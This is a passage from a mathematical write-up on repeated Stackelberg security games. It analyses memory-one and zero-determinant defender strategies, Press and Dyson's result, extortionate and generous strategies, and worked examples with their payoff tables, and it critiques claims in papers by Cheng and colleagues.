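The cycle requires the defender to know whether it has just caught the attacker once or twice in a row, and whether the attacker has ever departed from the cycle. A memory-one defender knows neither, so in Game A it gains nothing from repetition, as the following derivation shows.

Write 12 for the outcome in which the guard was at target 1 and the attack fell on target 2, and likewise for the other outcomes. Let p_s be the probability of guarding target 1 after outcome s, and let g be the attacker's best long-run average. The theory of Markov decision processes gives a number h_s for each outcome, which measures how favourable that outcome is to the attacker as a starting point. These numbers satisfy g + h_s = V(p_s), where V(p) is the larger of

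- L₁(p) = p(h₁₁ − 1) + (1 − p)(h₂₁ + 1), for an attack on target 1
- L₂(p) = p(h₁₂ + 3) + (1 − p)(h₂₂ − 1), for an attack on target 2.

A best response picks the larger one in all but a vanishing share of rounds. (These equations can fail if the guard, once at a certain target, never leaves it. The defender then averages at most −1.)

Suppose the defender averages more than 1/3. Then 4u_d + 3u_a ≤ 5 implies that g is below 11/9. In a single round, the defender's expected payoff plus half the attacker's is (1 − 2p) + (4p − 1)/2 = 1/2 if the attacker hits target 2, and (6p − 4) + (1 − 2p)/2 = 5p − 7/2 if the attacker hits target 1. The second sum is at most 1/2 if p ≤ 4/5. So if the attacker hit target 1 only when p was 4/5 or less, u_d + g/2 would be at most 1/2. Since g is at least 1/3, u_d would be at most 1/3. To earn more, the defender must make target 1 a best response at some p above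 4/5. Three steps show that this is impossible.

1. V is not at its lowest at p = 1, because V(1) ≥ L₂(1) = V(p₁₂) + 3 − g, which is greater than V(p₁₂).

2. At p = 1, target 2 is the only best response. Otherwise V(1) = L₁(1) = V(p₁₁) − 1 − g, which is less than V(p₁₁). As the larger of two straight lines, V is highest at one end, which must then be p = 0. There L₂(0) = V(p₂₂) − 1 − g is less than V(0), so L₁ is the larger. L₁ would then be at least as large as L₂ at both ends, and so everywhere. V would be a straight line falling to its lowest point at p = 1, which contradicts step 1.

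3. The two lines must therefore cross at some q above 4/5, with target 1 the best response below q and target 2 above it. By step 1, V rises between q and 1, so its lowest point is at q or at 0.
   - If it is at q, then V(q) = L₂(q) = qV(p₁₂) + (1 − q)V(p₂₂) + 4q − 1 − g ≥ V(q) + 4q − 1 − g. Hence g ≥ 4q − 1 > 11/5, but g is below 11/9.
   - If it is at 0, then V is highest at 1. At p = 1, L₂ exceeds L₁ by V(1) − V(p₁₁) + 1 + g, which is at least 1 + g. At p = 0, L₁ exceeds L₂ by V(0) − V(p₂₂) + 1 + g, which is at most 1 + g. The lines therefore cross at 1/2 or below, but q is above 4/5.

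The memory-one value of Game A is therefore exactly 1/3.

| Commitments allowed in Game A | Highest defender payoff |
|---|---|
| Maxmin mixture, any attacker | −1/4 |
| One-round mixtures | 1/3 |
| Memory-one strategies | 1/3 |
| All history-dependent strategies | 1 |

### Whether the threat is plausible

In this cycle, the attacker must knowingly attack a guarded target in two rounds out of three in exchange for one unopposed attack. This makes little sense for a terrorist at an airport, who could not continue to the third round after being stopped. It makes more sense for a persistent intruder in a computer network, who loses little when an attempt is blocked. Even then, few agencies could openly promise an intruder one unopposed attack every three rounds.

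The threat also works only if the attacker who departs from the cycle is the one punished. If a different attacker arrives each day, each cares about only one round, and the defender gets only the single-round value.

Whether the attacker follows a cycle also depends on its patience. Suppose the attacker values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, and the defender offers a more generous cycle that alternates between targets 1 and 2. The defender then averages 1/2 and the attacker 1. The attacker is most tempted to depart when it is due to be caught. From that point, following the cycle is worth (−1 + 3δ)/(1 + δ) per round, and departing is worth 3(1 − δ) + δ/3. Following is at least as good only if δ² + δ ≥ 3/2, or δ ≥ 0.823, so an attacker who discounts the next round by more than about 18 percent will take the immediate gain. No δ below 1 supports the original cycle, because discounting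 reduces the value of its free attack relative to the two captures that come first.

Carrying out the threat may also hurt the defender, who averages −2 if the attacker then keeps hitting target 1. In *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012), such "grim-trigger" threats are credible because the leader can commit to them. But an agency that lets its officers override the schedule, as the airport police do, would find it hard to commit to a permanent punishment.

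Without commitment, threats depend heavily on what the players can observe. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Hörner, Solan and Takahashi, 2025) studies strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high level of patience. When players see each other's actions perfectly, a wide range of payoffs remains possible. When they see only a noisy public signal and have no shared random device, players in these equilibria generically use only pure actions or play equilibria of the one-round game. A defender who can't commit and can't be sure where past attacks occurred should therefore not count on earning 1 in Game A. For most physical security, the single-round value seems a more sensible goal.

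### Memory and stationary strategies

Research on optimal commitment often uses stochastic games, in which the players' actions can change the state of the game and the payoffs depend on the state. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state. A repeated game becomes a stochastic game if the state is defined as the previous round's outcome, and the memory-one strategies are then exactly the stationary ones. So if a leader in a stochastic game can always find an optimal commitment that is stationary, a leader in a repeated game can always find one that is memory-one.

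In *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)*, Vorobeychik and Singh (2012) withdrew their earlier theorem that, for discounted payoffs, a leader can always do as well with a stationary strategy as with one that uses memory. Vincent Conitzer had supplied a counterexample. His game has two states, played in turn. In the first, the follower can take a tiny gain ε, which makes the leader lose a large amount M, or decline, which gives both players 0. In the second, the leader can make the follower lose M without losing anything itself. A stationary leader acts the same way in the second state whatever the follower did in the first, so the follower takes the gain and the leader loses M. A leader with memory can commit to punishing the follower only if it takes the gain, so the follower declines and the leader loses nothing. Because M can be arbitrarily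 large, so can the loss from using a stationary strategy. Vorobeychik and Singh note that stationary strategies suffice in zero-sum games and in games where both players have identical payoffs and discount factors.

*Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*, a follow-up letter by Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, calls stationary strategies "generally not optimal". It also shows that memory and signals can help together. A leader gains nothing by signaling its planned action to the follower in a single round, but it can gain in a stochastic game if it sends the signal at the right moment. In one example from their longer 2012 paper, the follower either takes 1 and ends the game, leaving the leader with nothing, or moves on to a second state where each player has two actions. One matching pair of actions gives the leader 2 and the follower a tiny ε, the other gives the leader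 0 and the follower 2, and mismatches give both players nothing. If the leader mixes almost evenly and tells the follower which action is coming, the follower expects slightly more than 1 from moving on, and the leader gets almost 1 on average, compared with 0 without the signal.

Letchford and colleagues compared the leader's payoff in random stochastic games when it can commit and send signals with its payoff in the best correlated equilibrium, where it can't commit. The advantage of commitment shrank as the players became more patient. Patient players can sustain many outcomes by threatening each other, so the leader has less need to commit. It still gains a lot from choosing which equilibrium they play.

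For ordinary repeated games, *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games* (Zuo and Tang, 2015) gives a linear program for the leader's best commitment when both players use machines. A machine is a set of internal states, possibly infinite, with rules for acting and for moving between them. As Collina and colleagues describe it, the program maximizes the leader's payoff while giving the follower at least the payoff it can secure for itself, as in the derivation above. The Game A strategy needs a machine with only four states, one for each position in the cycle and one for the punishment. Zuo and Tang also find that a leader with more memory than the follower can work out the follower's machine by brute force and exploit it.

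If the game has a known last round, threats lose their force near the end. Collina and colleagues solve this by putting the follower's worst outcomes first and its rewards last, so that it always has something to lose. In a 300-round version of Game A, the defender could guard target 1 throughout and require the attacker to hit it 199 times and then hit target 2 for the last 101 rounds. The attacker's total is −199 + 303 = 104. The most it can expect from departing at the start is 3 + 299/3, or about 102.7, and departing later gains it less relative to what it would earn by continuing. The defender averages 297/300 = 0.99. This requires commitment, because in the last 101 rounds the defender would rather guard target 2. Collina and colleagues prove in general that the gap between their construction's payoff and the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds.

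Other researchers study when stationary strategies work. *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues) distinguishes the true stationary SSE from a "fixed point equilibrium", which standard iterative methods compute efficiently. It examines when each exists and when the two coincide, a relationship earlier work had overlooked. *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues) finds that optimal strategies may need both memory and randomization when the players' discount factors differ enough. Defenders and attackers may well differ in patience, so the optimal strategy in a security game may not be stationary. For games in which players take turns, *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds an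 optimal commitment with signals in time polynomial in the size of the game.

### The ceiling in the zero-determinant papers

Cheng and colleagues use the memory-one ceiling in both of their papers on long-run averages. They define the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) as the pair of memory-one strategies that gives the defender its highest average payoff when the attacker best-responds. By Lemma 2 of their 2023 paper, in games with two targets, no zero-determinant strategy earns the defender more against a best response than the SSE does. Theorem 2 of their 2026 paper extends this bound to K targets.

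Both results follow from the definition of the SSE as the defender's best memory-one commitment. A ZD strategy is a memory-one commitment, so it can't do better. The 2026 proof consists only of this step. Both results are stated under assumptions about the payoffs, but the argument doesn't depend on them, so the bound also holds in games where coverage hurts the defender or helps the attacker.

In the abstract of the 2026 paper, Cheng and colleagues write that the "upper-bound performance" of ZD strategies "matches" that of the SSE. But Theorem 2 shows only that ZD strategies can't exceed that performance, and they acknowledge later in the paper that some games have no ZD strategy that reaches it.

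The bound also doesn't show how a ZD strategy's payoff compares with the single-round value. A memory-one strategy can earn more than that value, as tit for tat does in the prisoner's dilemma. In Game A the single-round and repeated-game ceilings are equal, so no ZD strategy can earn the defender more than 1/3.

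## Which linear payoff relations the defender can enforce

With a ZD strategy, the defender can earn at most 1/3 in Game A, but this ceiling doesn't determine which linear payoff relations the defender can enforce. The defender can enforce many such relations in some games and none in others.

### Press and Dyson's discovery

ZD strategies come from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game that researchers had studied for decades before Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found something new in it. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who remembers only the last round can hold the opponent's long-run average at any chosen number from 1, the payoff for mutual defection, to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, whatever the opponent does. More generally, the player can sometimes hold the two averages u_d and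 u_a on a line

αu_d + βu_a + γ = 0,

where α, β and γ are constants of its choosing. (The subscripts are those of the security game, with the defender as the player who enforces the line.)

The name comes from Press and Dyson's proof. When both players use memory-one strategies, the long-run average of any quantity is a ratio of two determinants. The numerator is a 4 × 4 determinant in which one column depends only on the first player's strategy and another lists the quantity's value after each of the four outcomes. If the first player chooses a strategy that makes these two columns match, the determinant is zero, and so is the average. Press and Dyson apply this to the quantity αu_d + βu_a + γ.

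Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, presents a simpler proof, without determinants, and credits it to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund. The proof uses the fact that a player must stop using an action about as often as they start using it.

### Why the relation holds

In a security game with two targets, the guard can't leave target 1 twice without returning in between. Over any number of rounds, the number of departures from target 1 therefore differs from the number of arrivals by at most one.

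To turn this into an equation, let q_n be the probability that the guard is at target 1 in round n, and let p_s again be the probability of guarding target 1 after outcome s. Define the movement m_s as

- p_s − 1 if the guard was at target 1 in outcome s
- p_s if the guard was at target 2.

The movement is the change in the probability of guarding target 1 from one round to the next, so its expected value in round n is q_{n+1} − q_n. Adding up T rounds cancels all the terms in the middle and leaves

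q_{T+1} − q_1,

which lies between −1 and 1. Divided by T, it goes to zero. The long-run average of m_s is therefore zero for any memory-one strategy.

The payoff combination has the value B(s) = αu_d(s) + βu_a(s) + γ in outcome s. If the defender sets m_s = φB(s) for some nonzero constant φ, the average of B must also go to zero, so the two average payoffs satisfy the chosen relation.

The proof holds for any attacker, including one that remembers the whole history or changes its plan at any time. Press and Dyson reach the same conclusion by showing that any long-memory strategy has a short-memory equivalent against the same opponent. If the attacker keeps varying its behaviour over longer and longer stretches, the players' average payoffs may never converge, but the linear combination of them still converges to zero.

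### Lines that the defender can enforce with two targets

Because p_s is a probability, the movement m_s must lie between −1 and 0 when the guard is at target 1, and between 0 and 1 when the guard is at target 2. So B must be zero or negative after every attack with the guard at one target, and zero or positive after every attack with the guard at the other. The size of B doesn't matter, because the defender can make φ as small as necessary.

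Ueda (2022), in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, proves that in repeated games with any finite number of players and actions, a player can enforce the relation if and only if one of its actions keeps B at or below zero and another keeps B at or above zero, whatever the other players do. The theorem excludes a B that is zero at every outcome, since that relation would hold however anyone played.

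Lemma 1 of the 2023 paper on long-run averages by Cheng and colleagues covers the case of two targets. It requires αu_d + βu_a to be at most −γ whenever the guard is at one target, and at least −γ whenever the guard is at the other. On a graph of the four payoff pairs, the line αu_d + βu_a = −γ must separate the two pairs for one guard position from the two for the other, though it may touch them.

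This makes Press and Dyson's result easy to check. A player who cooperates gives the opponent 3 or 5, and a player who defects gives the opponent 1 or 0. Every number from 1 to 3 separates these pairs, so the player can fix the opponent's average at any of them. The player's own payoff is 3 or 0 from cooperating and 5 or 1 from defecting. No number separates these two pairs, which agrees with Press and Dyson's finding that a player can't set its own average.

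In Game A, the combination 4u_d + 3u_a from the previous section is 5 when the guard is at target 1 and at most 1 when it is at target 2. The defender can therefore enforce 4u_d + 3u_a = k for any k from 1 to 5, and similar ranges exist for other slopes.

Press and Dyson point out that ZD strategies exist algebraically in every two-action game but may require probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1. In some security games this happens for every line. Consider this game, with the defender's payoff first:

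| | Guard at the attacked target | Guard at the other target |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on target 1 | (1, −2) | (−2, 1) |
| Attack on target 2 | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) |

This game is a standard security game and also meets the conditions of the 2023 paper, but the defender has no ZD strategy in it. If the attacker hits target 1 with probability 4/7 in every round, each player's expected payoff is 1/7 wherever the guard stands. If the defender could enforce a line, the average of B under this attack would be at most zero for one guard position and at least zero for the other. The two averages are equal, so both would be zero. B would then have to be zero at all four outcomes, which is impossible because the four payoff pairs don't lie on one line. Cheng and colleagues give a sufficient condition for at least one ZD strategy to exist and restrict the rest of their 2023 analysis to games that have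 one.

Ueda's broader existence results don't determine whether a given security game has a ZD strategy. A symmetric two-player game has one if its actions contain no cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Some games with such a cycle also have one, though rock-paper-scissors itself doesn't. Security games are rarely symmetric, because defenders and attackers have different payoffs. *On the implementation of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (Ueda 2023) also covers asymmetric games, but only if they are potential games with a nontrivial potential. In a potential game, a single function measures what each player gains by changing its own action. Every finite potential game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, at a maximum of that function. Game A has no such equilibrium, so it isn't a potential game, yet it has many ZD strategies. For a security game, it is best to check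 the signs of B directly.

### A strategy for Game A

For the line 4u_d + 3u_a = 4, the payoff combination B = 4u_d + 3u_a − 4 is positive when the guard is at target 1 and negative when it is at target 2. Ueda's construction divides |B| by its maximum, 17, so the defender changes position with probability |B|/17 and otherwise stays.

| Guard, attack | Payoffs | B | Probability of guarding target 1 next |
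|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | (2, −1) | 1 | 16/17 |
| 1, 2 | (−1, 3) | 1 | 16/17 |
| 2, 1 | (−4, 1) | −17 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | (1, −1) | −3 | 3/17 |

Suppose the attacker always hits target 1. The guard leaves target 1 with probability 1/17 and always comes straight back, so it spends 17 rounds in 18 there. The average payoffs are

- defender: (17 × 2 − 4)/18 = 5/3
- attacker: (−17 + 1)/18 = −8/9.

If the attacker always hits target 2, the guard leaves target 1 with probability 1/17 and returns with probability 3/17, so it spends three quarters of its time at target 1. The averages are

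- defender: (−3 + 1)/4 = −1/2
- attacker: (9 − 1)/4 = 2.

Both pairs are on the line, since 20/3 − 8/3 = 4 and −2 + 6 = 4. The line slopes downward, so an attacker who raises its own payoff lowers the defender's.

Ueda compares this kind of strategy to feedback control. When B is positive, the defender becomes more likely to switch to the position where B is negative, and vice versa. With the probabilities in the table, the expected average of 4u_d + 3u_a over T rounds is within 17/T of 4, or within 0.017 after 1,000 rounds. If the defender halves every probability of moving, it enforces the same line but may take longer to get close to it. The margin doubles to 34/T.

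The relation holds even if the attacker sees the guard's position before choosing a target, because the derivation uses only the link between one outcome and the guard's next position. In Game A, such an attacker could always hit the unguarded target. The guard would then spend 17 rounds in 18 at target 1, and the average payoffs would be −7/6 for the defender and 26/9 for the attacker, which still satisfy 4u_d + 3u_a = 4. The defender's average would be lower than the −1 it could get by always guarding target 1.

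Discounting makes enforcement harder, because early rounds count more and the later ones can't fully balance them. If each round counts for δ times the one before, the same cancellation leaves a term for the first round. The defender then has to satisfy

- δp_s − 1 + (1 − δ)q₁ = −φB(s) with the guard at target 1
- δp_s + (1 − δ)q₁ = −φB(s) with the guard at target 2,

where φ is positive. For the line above, keeping the probabilities between 0 and 1 requires

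- φ ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − q₁), from the outcomes with the guard at target 1
- 3φ ≥ (1 − δ)q₁, from an attack on target 2 with the guard there
- 17φ ≤ δ + (1 − δ)q₁, from an attack on target 1 with the guard at target 2.

Adding the first two inequalities gives 4φ ≥ 1 − δ, and combining the last two gives 14φ ≤ δ. Both can hold only if δ is at least 7/9. At exactly 7/9, the defender must start at target 1 with probability 3/4. Once it is at target 1 it stays there, and it moves there from target 2 only after an attack on target 1. Ueda notes more generally that discounting shrinks the range of possible ZD strategies.

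### More than two targets

With K targets, the guard has K positions, and the defender can give each position j a weight φ_j. As in the earlier argument about arrivals and departures, the expected change in weight from one round to the next must average zero in the long run. If this change equals B after every outcome, B must also average zero, so the defender enforces the line.

Once the guard is at position j, the weight can fall at most to the lowest weight and rise at most to the highest. After every attack, B must therefore satisfy

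φ_min − φ_j ≤ B ≤ φ_max − φ_j.

Theorem 1 of Cheng and colleagues (2026) consists of these inequalities, one pair for a covered target and another for an uncovered one. In the theorem, target K has the lowest weight, which is zero, so the defender may need to renumber the targets before applying it.

The inequalities imply that B can't be positive when the guard is at i₁, the position with the highest weight, or negative when the guard is at i₂, the position with the lowest weight. This is Ueda's condition again. In a security game, an attack on any other target has the same payoffs whether the guard is at i₁ or i₂, because the target is unguarded either way. B is therefore zero for that attack, which means the uncovered payoff pairs of all K − 2 other targets must lie exactly on the line.

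The remaining conditions concern only i₁ and i₂. B must be at most zero for i₁ covered and for i₂ uncovered, and at least zero for i₂ covered and for i₁ uncovered. The covered payoffs of the other targets don't matter, since the defender can enforce the line without ever guarding them.

Suppose Game A has a third target with uncovered payoffs of −2 for the defender and 4 for the attacker. This pair is on the line 4u_d + 3u_a = 4, so the defender can keep the strategy from the table and leave the guard in place after any attack on target 3. If the attacker hits target 3 in every round, the defender still enforces the relation, but the guard never moves to protect the target and the average payoffs stay at −2 and 4.

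How much choice the defender has depends on the number of targets:

- With two targets, no uncovered pair has to lie on the line. If the line can separate the two guard positions with some room to spare, the defender can vary both its slope and its height.
- With three targets, the line must pass through one of the uncovered pairs, so the defender can vary only the slope.
- With four targets, the line must pass through two of them. At most six lines do so if the four pairs are distinct, and each still has to satisfy the inequalities.
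- With five or more targets, at least three uncovered pairs must lie on one line. For generic payoffs they don't, and no ZD relation exists.

Theorem 1 of Cheng and colleagues gives only a condition for ZD strategies to exist, and that condition fails for almost all payoffs when there are five or more targets. Their statement that the theorem "guarantees the existence of ZD strategies" is therefore too strong, although they do include the equality for the K − 2 targets in the program they use to find the best ZD strategy.

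Their own application to connected devices illustrates the difficulty. A defender moves a protection service among K devices. If the attacker hits an unprotected device k, the defender incurs that device's average migration cost, and the attacker earns a fixed reward minus the cost of attacking it. The migration and attack costs of all but two devices must then satisfy the same linear equation. That could happen if nearly all the devices are identical, because devices with the same uncovered payoffs count as one point on the graph. If the costs vary independently across five or more devices, they will almost never satisfy such an equation.

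When a line exists, a player can enforce it with simple movements. Ueda's 2023 paper shows that the player can number its actions so that each move is between neighbours, one step up when B is positive and one step down when B is negative. A defender that finds large relocations expensive could therefore still use a ZD strategy if the order of the actions suits its network.

### Equalizers, extortion and generosity

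Researchers sort ZD strategies by the line they enforce. An equalizer has α = 0, which fixes the opponent's average payoff at one number. The other two types enforce

u_d − θ = χ(u_a − θ),

where θ is a baseline payoff and χ is a constant. With χ above 1, the strategy is extortionate, because the enforcer's gain over the baseline is always χ times the opponent's. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund describe such strategies as guaranteeing a surplus larger than the co-player's by a fixed percentage. With χ between 0 and 1, the strategy is generous, and the opponent gains more. If χ is exactly 1, both players get the same average. Tit for tat does this in the prisoner's dilemma, so it was a ZD strategy long before anyone had a name for the class.

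Press and Dyson give an extortionate strategy for the prisoner's dilemma with θ = 1 and χ = 3. The extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and 0 after mutual defection. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it about 1.91 and the extortioner about 3.73. The extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is then about 2.73, three times the opponent's gain of about 0.91.

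Extortion works here because the relation slopes upward, so an opponent who raises its own payoff also raises the extortioner's. The line in Game A slopes downward. It can be written with θ = 4/7 and χ = −3/4, and it would count as generous under the definition in Cheng and colleagues (2026), which requires only χ ≤ 1. That name is misleading because each player gains on this line only at the other's expense.

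Game A has no equalizer ZD strategy because no number separates the attacker's payoffs when the guard is at target 1 (−1 and 3) from those when the guard is at target 2 (1 and −1). In their 2023 paper on long-run averages, Cheng and colleagues write that the defender can fix the attacker's payoff if, with the guard at target 1, the attacker does better by attacking target 1 than target 2. Their assumptions rule that condition out, and two of its subscripts seem to be in the wrong order. Their Lemma 1 leads instead to the condition that, at one of the targets, the attacker must do at least as well with the guard there as without it.

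The non-standard payoffs from the first section, where a guard at target 1 benefits the attacker, satisfy this condition. The attacker gets 0 or 1 when the guard is at target 1, and −1/2 or −1 when it is at target 2. The defender can therefore hold the attacker's average payoff at any value from −1/2 to 0. Cheng and colleagues examine equalizers of this kind in their paper on discounted payoffs.

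### Fixed mixtures also enforce a line

A defender can enforce a linear relation without reacting to earlier rounds. If it guards target 1 with the same probability c in every round, each attack on target 1 has one fixed pair of expected payoffs, and each attack on target 2 has another. Whatever the attacker does, the average payoffs are a weighted average of these two pairs, so they lie on the line through them. In Game A the pairs are (−4 + 6c, 1 − 2c) and (1 − 2c, −1 + 4c).

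| c | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−4, 1) | (1, −1) | 2u_d + 5u_a = −3 |
| 1/3 | (−2, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3) | u_a = 1/3 |
| 1/2 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | u_a = u_d + 1 |
| 5/8 | (−1/4, −1/4) | (−1/4, 3/2) | u_d = −1/4 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | (−1, 3) | 4u_d + 3u_a = 5 |

The SSE mixture, c = 1/3, holds the attacker's payoff at 1/3, which no ZD strategy in this game can do. The maxmin mixture, c = 5/8, fixes the defender's own payoff. Every mixture between the two enforces an upward-sloping relation.

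Most of these mixtures are not ZD strategies. For a fixed mixture, the movement is c − 1 when the guard is at target 1 and c when it is at target 2, whichever target is attacked. A ZD strategy needs movements proportional to B, so B would have to take one value for both attacks when the guard is at target 1 and a different value for both when it is at target 2. This is possible only if the line through the two payoff pairs for one guard position is parallel to the line through the two pairs for the other. In Game A, the slopes are −4/3 and −2/5, so the lines are not parallel. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) finds a similar condition for the prisoner's dilemma, where an unconditional strategy is a ZD strategy only if the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection have the same sum as the two players' payoffs when only one defects.

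Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, prove that these two kinds are the only memory-one strategies that enforce a linear payoff relation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They examine every way Press and Dyson's determinant can be zero, not only the case of two matching columns. The result still holds when players sometimes misread each other's actions. When they pair win-stay lose-shift, a memory-one strategy of neither kind, with 1,000 random opponents, the payoffs don't fall on a line. Their proof uses the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so it doesn't establish the same result for security games.

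Unlike ZD strategies, fixed mixtures enforce a linear payoff relation only if the attacker can't see the draw before choosing a target. At c = 1/2, an attacker who sees the draw and always hits the unguarded target gets 2 on average and leaves the defender with −5/2, so the relation u_a = u_d + 1 no longer holds.

With three or more targets, a fixed mixture gives one expected payoff pair for each target, and these pairs usually don't lie on a line. But if the guard has enough time to make the attacker indifferent among all the targets, every pair has the same attacker payoff, and the mixture fixes the attacker's average at that payoff. The defender can do this in some games with five or more targets and generic payoffs, even though it has no ZD strategy in those games.

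## When a linear relation reaches the ceiling

When the defender enforces a linear relation between the payoffs, the attacker can still choose where on the line they end up. If the line slopes upward, an attacker that maximizes its own payoff also maximizes the defender's, even if it would prefer to harm the defender.

Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma works the same way. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) shows that the best reply to an upward-sloping ZD strategy is, in effect, to cooperate in every round. This result holds for all social dilemmas in which two cooperators together earn more than a lone defector and its victim.

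A line that slopes upward can still fall short of the ceiling. In Game A, guarding each target half the time enforces u_a = u_d + 1. The attacker moves to the top of that line, at (0, 1), where the defender gets 0, less than the 1/3 it could get from a different mixture. To reach the ceiling, the line must also end at an outcome that no other commitment could improve on for the defender. The obvious candidate is the outcome with the defender's highest payoff in the game.

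### Two targets

Theorem 2 of the 2023 paper on long-run averages by Cheng and colleagues compares the best ZD strategy with the SSE in games with two targets. Its first case has two conditions. The defender's covered payoff must be at least as high at target 1 as at target 2, and the attacker must do at least as well at target 1 with the guard there as without it. The defender can then enforce

u_a − U_a^c(1) = k(u_d − U_d^c(1))

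for any slope k from 0 up to

(U_a^c(1) − U_a^u(1)) / (U_d^c(1) − U_d^u(1)),

which is the attacker's gain from coverage at target 1 divided by the defender's.

The line passes through the payoffs for a guarded attack on target 1, where the defender gets its highest payoff in the game. If k is positive, this point also gives the attacker the highest payoff it can reach on the line, so a best-responding attacker chooses it. No commitment can give the defender more than the game's highest payoff, so the ZD strategy matches the defender's SSE payoff.

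The theorem's displayed formula contains a misprint. It sets the loss to zero whenever the defender's payoff at target 1 is at least as high with the guard there as without. The paper's assumptions make this true in every game, so the formula's second line would never apply. The proof and the discussion after the theorem instead divide the cases by the attacker's payoffs at target 1.

### Game C

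Game C differs from Game A only at target 1, where the attacker gets 1 if the guard is there and 0 if not. It is not a standard security game, but it still meets the 2023 condition that the attacker always prefers the target without the guard. For instance, when the guard is at target 1, the attacker gets 1 there and 3 at target 2.

In a single round, the change doesn't help the defender. If the defender guards target 1 with probability c, the attacker gets c from target 1 and −1 + 4c from target 2. These payoffs are equal at c = 1/3, as in Game A, and the single-round Stackelberg value is still 1/3.

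In the repeated game, the defender can use any slope k from 0 to 1/6. The table uses k = 1/12, so the line is u_a − 1 = (u_d − 2)/12, and B = (u_a − 1) − (u_d − 2)/12.

| Guard, attack | Payoffs | B | Probability of guarding target 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | (−1, 3) | 9/4 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | (−4, 0) | −1/2 | 2/9 |
| 2, 2 | (1, −1) | −23/12 | 23/27 |

B is never negative when the guard is at target 1 and never positive when it is at target 2, so the line is enforceable. Multiplying B by −4/9 gives the movement, which determines the probabilities.

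If the attacker always hits target 1, the guard eventually arrives there and never leaves, so the defender averages 2 and the attacker 1. If the attacker always hits target 2, the defender averages 0.08 and the attacker 0.84. An attacker that could see the guard and always hit the unguarded target would do even worse, averaging 6/11 while the defender averages −38/11. All three pairs are on the line. Since the defender can't average more than 2, the attacker can't average more than 1.

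An attacker that has settled on target 1 can gain 2 by hitting target 2 once for a payoff of 3, but the guard then moves to target 2 for certain. If the attacker hits target 2 again, it gets −1 instead of 1, which cancels the gain. The guard may also stay at target 2 for another round, with probability 4/27, which lowers the attacker's payoff further. If the attacker instead returns to target 1 immediately, it loses only 1 in that round, but the guard follows with probability only 2/9.

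This works only if the attacker is patient. Against these probabilities, an attacker that values each round at less than about 0.87 of the previous one would rather take the payoff of 3.

The defender's average of 2 is the most the game allows, so it equals both the memory-one ceiling and the ceiling with unlimited memory. It is six times the single-round value. The attacker also earns more, 1 instead of the 1/3 it gets at the single-round SSE. A defender that always guarded target 1 without reacting would get only −1, because the attacker would go to target 2 every time.

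### What an upward slope requires

Game C works because the attacker prefers target 1 guarded rather than unguarded. The following derivation shows that every upward-sloping or flat ZD relation needs a target like this.

Write the line as u_a = ku_d + b with k ≥ 0, and let B = u_a − ku_d − b. By Ueda's condition, there must be one guard position, i, where B is at least zero for every attack, and another, j, where B is at most zero for every attack. Consider an attack on target i. With the guard at i, it meets the guard, so

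U_a^c(i) − kU_d^c(i) − b ≥ 0.

With the guard at j, it doesn't, so

U_a^u(i) − kU_d^u(i) − b ≤ 0.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

U_a^c(i) − U_a^u(i) ≥ k(U_d^c(i) − U_d^u(i)).

Coverage helps the defender, so the right side is at least zero. The attacker must therefore do at least as well at target i when it is covered as when it is uncovered, and strictly better if the line slopes upward. The argument holds for any number of targets.

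The inequality also caps the slope at the attacker's gain from coverage at that target divided by the defender's. In Game C the attacker gains 1 and the defender 6, so the maximum slope is 1/6. In a standard security game the attacker loses from coverage at every target, so no ZD relation is flat or upward-sloping. The inequality doesn't apply to the fixed mixtures that enforce upward-sloping lines in Game A, because they don't require B to have the right sign after every outcome.

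### Many targets

Theorem 3 of the 2026 paper by Cheng and colleagues gives a program for finding what they call an ideal ZD strategy, one that earns the defender as much as the SSE, with any number of targets. Let B^c(t) and B^u(t) be the values of B = αu_d + βu_a + γ after an attack on target t with and without the guard there. The program looks for constants with α ≤ 0 and β ≥ 0 such that

- B^c(1) = 0
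- B^u(1) ≥ 0
- B^c(K) ≥ 0 and B^u(K) ≤ 0
- B^u(k) = 0 for every target k from 2 to K − 1.

In the proof, target 1 is the target with the defender's highest covered payoff. The signs of α and β make the line flat or upward-sloping, the first equation makes it pass through the defender's best outcome, and the remaining conditions make it enforceable. The reasoning is then the same as with two targets.

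Setting all three constants to zero satisfies the program in every game, but it describes no line. The first step of the paper's algorithm requires only a feasible solution, so a computer could return this one. Requiring β = 1 rules it out without excluding any line that satisfies the program. If β were 0 and α negative, B^u(K) would be positive, because the defender's uncovered payoff at target K is below its best covered payoff.

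The program has a more serious limitation, which follows from subtracting the first equation from the conditions on the other uncovered targets. For every target k other than 1,

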